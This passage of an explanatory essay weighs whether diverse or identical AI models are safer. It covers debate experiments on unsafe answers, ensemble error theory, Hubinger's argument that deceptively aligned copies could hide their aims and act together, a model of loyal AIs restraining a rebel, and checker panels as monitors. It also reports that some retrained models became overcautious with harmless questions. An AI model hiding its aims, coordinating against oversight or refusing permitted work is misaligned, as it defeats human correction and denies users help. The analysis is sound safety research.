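| Method | All three | Mistral | Llama | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer each | 38.7 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 35.7 |
| Each model revises alone | 32.9 | 48.5 | 19.1 | 31.0 |
| The models debate | 28.8 | 37.2 | 21.3 | 27.9 |
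| The models debate with a questioner | 21.0 | 25.7 | 15.8 | 21.6 |

Models that only reconsidered their own answers achieved more than half of the improvement that debate brought over single answers. Debate with the other models reduced the rate further, from 32.9 to 28.8 per cent, and in a second trio from 37.0 to 34.7 per cent. Mistral, the least safe member of the first trio, benefited most, while Llama, the safest, did slightly worse with the others than alone. Some models started with a cautious answer but gave an unsafe one later in the discussion.

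The questioner only prompted the other models for reasons, but it helped more than one might expect. Unsafe answers became less common over the rounds even when the researchers gave the role to a small Llama model instead of GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that the improvement didn't come only from GPT-4o-mini, which is fairly safe, steering the others towards its own answers. Having to defend an answer may help a model detect a fault in it.

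Asad and colleagues also enlarged the first trio. Adding a small Gemini model left the average share of unsafe answers across all members almost unchanged, at 29.1 per cent compared with 28.9 in a repeat of the trio's debate. Adding GPT-4o-mini as a fifth debater lowered it to 24.5. The researchers acknowledge that part of the fall may be due to the new members being safer, but all of it could be. If the first four went on exactly as before and the fifth gave unsafe answers 6 per cent of the time, the average would fall to 24.5 without any member correcting another.

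The larger panels disagreed more. The share of rounds that contained both safe and unsafe answers rose from 39 per cent with three models to 57 per cent with five. But members changed from an unsafe answer to a safe one slightly less often, partly because fewer of their answers were unsafe to begin with. To separate the effect of diversity from that of safety, an experimenter would have to add a model that is no safer than the existing members but has different faults, and see whether those members improve.

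In another trio, Asad and colleagues included GPT-OSS-20B, a model with very strict safety training. It gave unsafe answers to only about 1 per cent of requests, but it usually refused briefly and took no further part. In one debate, Grok-3-mini dropped its unsafe answer in the second round and suggested that GPT-OSS explain why the request was a problem. The third model carried on as before. A model with sound values may help correct the others by example, but its example alone isn't enough, and explaining its reasons would probably help more.

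The largest models in the study improved over three rounds. Grok-4's share of unsafe answers fell from 5.5 to 0.5 per cent, and that of the full-sized DeepSeek R1 fell from 28.3 to 2.5 per cent. The study didn't test these models revising their answers alone, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the other models.

### Partly aligned agents and planted flaws

Hector Zenil and colleagues argue that nobody can fully align an advanced AI, and suggest as a safeguard a population of differing, partly aligned agents that keep one another in check. Their experiment measured how far models' opinions moved when people or other models intervened in a discussion. A model can be talked out of a good view as well as a bad one, so movement alone doesn't show that such a population would improve. The proposal also depends on the agents having different faults. If they are all a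 little too ready to side with employers, they will correct the faults they don't share but not that one, and the cleaner will be no better off.

In a direct test, an experimenter could train a known value flaw into a model, such as giving too little weight to people who can't complain, then ask copies of that model, models from other developers and people to review its advice. Since the experimenter chose the flaw, there would be an answer key, which most research on values lacks. None of the debate experiments described here did this. Nilayam and colleagues planted a fault of a kind by telling one copy to mislead the others about mathematics, but it had the same weights as the honest copies and differed only in its instructions. In *RedDebate*, the models had whatever faults their training had left, and nobody knew in advance which faults they shared.

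### Training models that err in different places

Panels of existing models are limited to the differences their developers happened to produce. Cohen and colleagues ask how a developer could produce useful differences deliberately. Their theory concerns programs that learn from examples to give yes-or-no answers, such as whether to approve a loan. It measures how often all the programs on a panel get the same case wrong.

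Let q be the chance that a single round of training produces a program that gets a particular case wrong. If a developer trains t programs on separate, independently collected sets of examples, the chance that all of them get that case wrong is

qᵗ

If q is 20 per cent, three programs would all fail on the case 0.8 per cent of the time. But each program needs enough examples to learn well by itself, so three programs need about three times the data.

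Developers can sometimes get a similar benefit from a single set of examples by training several times with fresh random choices. This works if the errors come mainly from those choices and not from the examples. To make this precise, Cohen and colleagues imagine fixing the random choices and training on two different sets of examples. Let ρ be an upper limit on the chance that the two resulting programs disagree about the case. If q is below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible sets of examples, the chance that k programs trained on the same set all fail is at most

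(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

Consistency across sets of examples can help produce variety among programs. If changing the examples rarely changes the answer, most errors must come from the random choices in training, and each new run makes those choices again and may avoid the errors. Suppose q is 10 per cent and ρ is 1 per cent. For at least nine in ten sets of examples, three programs would all fail on the case at most 2.7 per cent of the time.

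Methods this consistent need a lot of data, and the amount grows roughly as the square of 1/ρ or faster, so Cohen and colleagues recommend separate sets of examples for most purposes. They also point out that, for a fixed amount of data, two programs trained on half each can have fewer joint failures than one program trained on all of it and used twice.

Neither method helps if the data includes nobody from a small group of qualified applicants. If the group makes up one applicant in a thousand, a developer who collects a thousand examples has a 37 per cent chance of missing it entirely. With five thousand examples the chance is below 1 per cent. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a developer can make joint failures rarer only by collecting more data.

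The theory has a more serious limit for value errors, because it assumes that every example is labeled correctly. If most raters think it acceptable to pay a cleaner late, every set of ratings the developer collects will teach the same error. The developer would need raters who disagree on that point and would have to keep their ratings separate, because the majority would outvote the minority in a pooled set.

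Under the theory, a panel also succeeds if at least one member gets the case right. This test suits a loan applicant who can try several banks, or a panel that sends every disagreement to a human reviewer. It is too generous for a majority vote, because a lone dissenter is outvoted even when correct.

Language models learn from so much text that few developers would want to split it up and train a separate model on each part. It would be much cheaper to tune several versions of one base model, each on ratings from a different group of people. Goel and colleagues found that tuned models resembled one another more than their base versions did, which suggests that tuning affects how much models differ. The versions would still share any errors from the base model's training text.

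### After the decision

If one model advises paying a cleaner late, two others can outvote it or even persuade it in a debate, but this corrects only that decision. The model will not give better advice on its own the next day unless someone uses the argument to write new instructions for it or to train it.

Asad and colleagues tried both. Whenever a debate contained an unsafe answer, another model wrote a short lesson about what had gone wrong. In one version of the system, the debaters received relevant lessons as notes with later requests. In another, the researchers trained each debater on all the lessons so far, and repeated this after every ten new ones. These are the percentages of unsafe answers in debates with a questioner:

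| Trio | No lessons | Notes | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Llama and Phi | 21.0 | 15.2 | 14.1 | 6.1 |
| Gemma, Qwen and a small DeepSeek R1 | 28.9 | 6.4 | 12.6 | 2.3 |

The training reduced unsafe answers in some panel members much more than in others. Qwen's unsafe answers fell from 28.6 to 2.6 per cent and Llama's from 15.8 to 4.6, but Phi's stayed at 21.6. On a second collection of less direct requests, Phi and the small R1 gave more unsafe answers after training than before. Some models also became too cautious. With both notes and training, Mistral fully answered 60 per cent of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 74 per cent, though Llama answered slightly more of them than before.

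The lessons carried over to new situations, at least when Qwen had notes from the earlier debates. With those notes, but without the other models, its rate of unsafe answers to a set of deliberately tricky requests fell from 41.5 to 6.5 per cent.

Llama Guard decided which of the debaters' answers were mistakes. Asad and colleagues kept it separate because debaters who all share a flawed belief may be unable to correct each other. This works for faults that Llama Guard can recognize, but if it shares the debaters' fault, the system will record no mistake and write no lesson. Disagreement within the panel could still alert a human reviewer, who would have to read the arguments and decide which model, if any, needs retraining. A reviewer who always sided with the majority would train dissenting models to drop their good objections along with their bad ones.

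Training models on their disagreements may also make them disagree less often. In debates among five models, the share of rounds with both safe and unsafe answers fell from 57 to 22 per cent once the models shared notes. Much of that drop is welcome, because it came with far fewer unsafe answers. But models that learn the same lessons become more alike, and if one of the lessons is wrong, the panel may have no member left that contradicts it. A developer could guard against this by keeping a few models on the panel but out of the shared training.

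## When sameness is safer than diversity

A panel that includes a few models unlike the rest is more likely to catch a fault that most of its members share. But each new kind of model may bring its own fault, and some faults do great damage even if only one system has them. A burglar who can choose among five doors needs only one weak lock, and using five different makes of lock raises the chance that at least one is weak.

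### Why advanced AI systems may be alike

Evan Hubinger argued in 2020 that when AI becomes very powerful, the systems in use at any one time will probably be much alike. He was mainly concerned with their alignment. Even if many organizations develop AI slowly, they might still end up with systems that have much the same structure and aims.

Hubinger's main reason is cost. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that can afford to train one can also afford to run many copies. For a new job, it will usually adapt its existing model instead of training another from scratch, and most other organizations will find it cheaper to buy access than to build a rival. Some will compete anyway, such as a government that doesn't want its security to depend on another country's AI. Hubinger expects even these competitors to copy whatever has already worked,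 because a failed training run would be expensive.

He also expects the similarity to last. Developers will probably use the first advanced system to help build its successor, or train it further to produce one, so the new system is likely to resemble the old one in its alignment. Smaller and more reckless groups will eventually be able to afford a system like the first, but he argues that the best systems will by then be so far ahead that the newcomers' systems pose little threat.

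In the discussion that followed, one participant compared this with the fighter planes of the Second World War. The Messerschmitt 109, the Spitfire and the Zero had different strengths, but all three were metal-skinned monoplanes with propellers. Another pointed out that the Manhattan Project developed two quite different atomic bombs at once because nobody knew which would work better. Several companies now train their own leading models, so buying access has not replaced competition. But those models share more errors as they become more accurate.

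### What Hubinger concludes

If all the systems are aligned to about the same degree, people with trustworthy AIs are unlikely to face an untrustworthy one of similar strength. Hubinger also expects systems with nearly identical weights to cooperate easily, which makes a disaster from failed bargaining between AIs less likely.

But easy cooperation is also dangerous. Researchers use the term *deceptive alignment* for a model that behaves well in training only because it is waiting for a chance to pursue other aims. If it were the only such system, it might act too early, because its developer could replace it or a rival could act first. People might then catch it and have time to respond. Copies that share a hidden aim have less reason to hurry, since a successor would probably have the same aim. They could wait until they were likely to succeed and then all act together.

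Hubinger therefore expects that, by default, developers will get no warning from a deceptive model doing obvious harm in the real world while there is still time to respond. He concludes that they must get the first advanced system right before release and should not count on correcting it afterwards.

### Alike in some ways and not in others

The most detailed reply at the time objected to treating similarity as a single quality. Its author expected AI systems to share learning algorithms but differ in *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job, and thought that alignment depends a good deal on fine-tuning. Hubinger answered that this is true only up to a point. He thinks that once a model is general enough to do every job, fine-tuning just directs it to the right one without changing its underlying aims.

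The evidence so far is mixed. When Asad and colleagues trained models on lessons from their debates, Qwen's unsafe answers almost disappeared, while Phi's stayed as common as before. The experiment measured answers, not hidden aims, so it can't settle the dispute, but it shows that the same further training can affect two models very differently.

Hubinger's critic also pointed out that humans are built very much alike and still fail to cooperate. Even exact copies could come into conflict if each wanted something for itself or its own user. For example, two copies working for rival bidders at an auction have the same weights, but only one can win. Hubinger accepted that copies might have such preferences, but he most feared bargaining between people and a misaligned AI, and thought other disputes were less likely to lead to extreme threats.

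Hubinger and the critic disagreed most about warnings. The critic listed the main kinds of warning, and similarity seemed to make only one of them less likely, the kind where another AI exposes the misaligned one. A deceptive system could still be too incompetent to hide, or a researcher could expose it. Assuming that progress is gradual and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI could cause such incidents, the critic gave rough odds of 90 per cent for deception on the scale of embezzlement, 60 per cent for something like an AI secretly blowing up a building, and 20 per cent for a failed attempt to take over the world. Another participant sided with Hubinger and compared deceptive AIs to a mutinous crew that gives the captain no warning because it keeps quiet until it is strong enough to win.

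The comparison with a crew also suggests a weakness in Hubinger's argument. A mutiny becomes harder to hide as more sailors join it, because any one of them can give it away. Thousands of copies would have to keep the same secret while working on different tasks, and copies of today's models can respond quite differently to different text.

### When one dangerous system is enough

Suppose each of five AI systems has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If all five are copies of one model, either all are dangerous or none is. If they are independent models, any number from none to five may be dangerous. The last column is for models that are partly alike, with an assumed 5 per cent chance that a common cause makes all five dangerous and enough separate risk to bring each model's total to 10 per cent.

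| Dangerous systems needed for harm | Five copies | Five independent models | Five partly similar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10% | 41% | 28% |
| At least three | 10% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| All five | 10% | 0.001% | 5.0% |

The 41 per cent is the chance that not all five are safe, or 1 − 0.9⁵, and the 0.001 per cent is 0.1⁵.

Copies are safer than different models if one bad system is enough to cause the harm. A criminal who wants help with a weapon can ask five different models and needs only one to agree. Different models are safer if the harm requires a majority of the models to fail, as when a panel of models votes on whether an employer may pay his cleaner late. They are safer still if all five must fail, as when a job applicant gets no interview anywhere because every employer's model has rejected her.

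When harms add up, the average harm is the same whether five employers follow advice from copies of one model or from five different systems. Copies make the harm less frequent but more widespread when it happens.

The partly similar models are probably the most realistic. Where one bad system is enough to cause harm, their risk is still almost three times that of copies. But they only halve the risk where a majority is needed, because shared faults take away much of the benefit of variety.

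These figures assume that nobody stops a dangerous system. When at least one of five independent models is dangerous, only one is dangerous in about 80 per cent of cases, and the other four might be able to restrain it. They would have to succeed about three times in four to bring the risk down from 41 per cent to 10 per cent, the risk with copies.

### Whether the others could stop it

The essay *“Redundant” AI alignment* models this contest. It imagines many instances of a superhuman AI, each looking after a different person, and asks whether the rest could shut down one that got out of control. Each AI has a capability drawn at random from the same distribution, and a probability p of turning against people. The others can stop a rebel if their joint strength, C, is greater than its capability:

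C = a × (total capability of the M strongest others) / Mᶜ

They choose the number of members, M, that makes C largest. The exponent c measures how much capability a group loses when its members work together. If c is 0, the members' capabilities add up, and if it is 1 or more, a group is no stronger than its strongest member. The factor a is below 1 when escaping is easier than catching.

Suppose a is 1, and a rebel with a capability of 5 faces four AIs with a capability of 2 each. If the four cooperate perfectly, their combined strength is 8 and they stop the rebel. If c is 0.5, their combined strength is 8/2, or 4, and the rebel escapes.

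When a is 1 and the AIs can't usefully combine, only the strongest can escape, and nobody can stop it. The risk is then the chance that the strongest rebels, however many others there are. If more capable AIs are also more likely to rebel, adding AIs increases the risk, because the strongest of many tends to be more capable than the strongest of a few.

The essay assigns a range of plausible values to each quantity. It puts p at 5 per cent on average and c anywhere between 0 and 1. It usually puts a below 1, because a rebel can hide its intentions until the best moment. For an early period when the AIs are still fairly close in capability, it reports a risk of catastrophe of at most 15 per cent with ten AIs, at 95 per cent confidence. With 200 AIs, it reports a risk of 1 per cent or less, with very high confidence.

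These results look too favourable for the stated assumptions. The middle values of the essay's ranges are about 3.6 per cent for p, 0.5 for c and 0.37 for a. A rough calculation from the formula with these values suggests that about three of ten AIs would be strong enough to escape if they rebelled, which makes the risk about 10 per cent. With 200 AIs, one or two could escape, and the risk is about 6 per cent. A single AI with nothing to restrain it would pose a risk of 3.6 per cent. Adding AIs to a single one thus increases the danger, as it does in the first row of the table above, though 200 are safer than ten.

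The essay's explanation of why the benefit fades doesn't depend on those results. It assumes that improvements arrive at random and that each multiplies an AI's capability. Some AIs will receive more improvements by luck, and repeated multiplication turns a small lead into a huge one. An AI one standard deviation above the middle is about 2.7 times as capable as the middle one in the early period, and about 24 times as capable in the later period, given the essay's assumption that the variance equals the mean. The strongest AI may then outmatch all the others together, and the essay finds that risks above 10 per cent remain quite likely even with 200 AIs. It still recommends redundancy while superhuman AI is new, but predicts that its value will fall, perhaps quickly.

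A more basic problem is that the essay describes instances of one AI, but its calculation assumes that each one rebels independently. If they have the same weights, whatever turns one against people may well turn the rest, and then none are left to stop it. The essay mentions that rebels might hide their plans and help each other, but it leaves this out of the calculation.

Copies have one advantage in the model, since none is much stronger than the others. With the middle values for a and c, eight loyal AIs can always stop a rebel of equal capability. The safest population would therefore be AIs that are equally capable but have no common reason to rebel. Copies meet only the first condition, and models from rival developers may meet only the second. The population of differing, partly aligned agents that Zenil and colleagues propose would have to meet both.

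### One dominant AI or many competing ones

In the redundancy model, an AI's values don't change as it competes. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, AI researcher Beren Millidge asked how competition would affect those values. He contrasted "AI monotheism", in which one system becomes far more powerful than everything else, with "AI polytheism", in which perhaps trillions of systems compete. If one system dominates, its alignment is almost all that matters, because nothing can hold it in check.

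Many people expect the competitive future to end badly too. Millidge takes this worry from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. AIs can copy themselves very quickly, so they might multiply until resources run short. AIs that used any resources to be kind would then lose out to those that didn't, and any values their makers had given them would disappear.

Millidge doubts that competition works this way. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced all the others. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specializing against it. He compares this to people banding together against someone who is taking over. He thinks human kindness has a similar origin, because people who cooperated and punished cheats did better than people who fought alone.

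He adds that this happens only when the competitors have roughly equal power, have something to gain from each other, and deal with each other repeatedly, remembering who cheated. They must also be unable to calculate every time whether cheating would benefit them. AIs might not meet these conditions. Millidge also notes that an AI can be stronger than any other and still be weaker than all the others together, a distinction that also matters in the redundancy model.

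Copies could upset this balance. Millidge argues that empires stop growing largely because rulers can't fully trust their generals and tax collectors. An AI could send a copy of itself instead and stay in constant contact with it. He thinks that if such cooperation becomes very easy, many minds might merge into a few enormous ones, and perhaps finally into one. Hubinger treated easy cooperation partly as protection against conflict between AIs, but in Millidge's account it also removes one of the main limits on how much power a single AI can gather.

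Millidge says he has no really good answers about what to do in a world of many AIs. His preliminary advice is to align as many as possible, so that the aligned majority can band together against the occasional dangerous one. He doesn't think they all need the same values, as long as the values they share are reasonably good for people. Human societies work in a similar way, and both depend on a majority that lacks the fault in question.

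Several commenters on the talk objected that cooperation among AIs need not include humans. One noted that people cooperate with others of similar power but have treated other species far worse. Another distinguished caring about a friend from calculating that the friendship is useful, because someone who only calculates will betray an ally as soon as the calculation changes.

An earlier post on Millidge's website, *the singularity as cognitive decoupling* (2023), is much bleaker than the talk. It argues that if AI develops gradually, competition will eventually remove people from the economy whether or not alignment succeeds. Some might live for a while on early investments, but that would require property rights to last forever among vastly smarter competitors, which the post calls "unlikely in the extreme".

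The talk doesn't really remove this worry. If decent treatment depends on roughly equal power, people will have to stay about as powerful as the AIs. Millidge suggests linking brains directly to computers, which he expects to become possible, but a society that relies on such links has no protection until they exist.

### Finding and repairing a shared fault

A fault that appears in every copy gives people more chances to notice it. Suppose a fault shows up once in 10,000 conversations. A tester who reads 10,000 conversations with one model has a 63 per cent chance of seeing it. If she instead reads 2,000 conversations with each of five models, each with a different but equally rare fault, she has an 18 per cent chance of seeing any particular fault and about a one in 5,000 chance of seeing all five.

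Uniformity makes errors easier to find only if a tester recognizes them when she sees them. She will notice a false date however many models she uses, but if she sees nothing wrong with paying wages late, she can read the same bad advice a hundred times without objecting. She is more likely to question it if another model gives the opposite advice, so variety can draw attention to errors that people have overlooked.

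Once someone finds a fault in a model, one round of retraining can remove it from every copy. If five developers have different models, each has to learn of the problem, accept that it is one, and find a fix that works for its own model. But a bad fix to a shared model spreads just as widely as a good one, and training meant to make a model safer can backfire on some requests, as it did with two of Asad and colleagues' models. A developer can limit this risk by first giving the new version to a small share of users, though this makes the copies less uniform for a time.

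Repair also takes time, which some harms don't allow. An employer who paid his cleaner late on a model's advice can apologize and pay her, and the developer can correct the model for next month. But a developer may never get the chance to retrain a system that has escaped its control. The ease of repairing copies would therefore help least with the most serious harms if Hubinger is right that copies with a hidden aim could wait and act together.

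A developer can get some of the benefits of both sameness and diversity by using one thoroughly tested model to do the work and several different models to check the results. Using several different models for the work would raise the chance that at least one of them is dangerous. If the checkers can only alert a human reviewer, a fault in one of them usually does little more than waste the reviewer's time.

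Suppose each checker misses a certain fault 30 per cent of the time and wrongly objects to 2 per cent of good answers. Five copies that always agree would do no better than one. If the five were independent, they would all miss the fault only about 0.2 per cent of the time, but at least one of them would object to nearly 10 per cent of the good answers. Real models share some errors, so the gain would be smaller. The reviewer would also have to keep reading the objections carefully when most of them were wrong.
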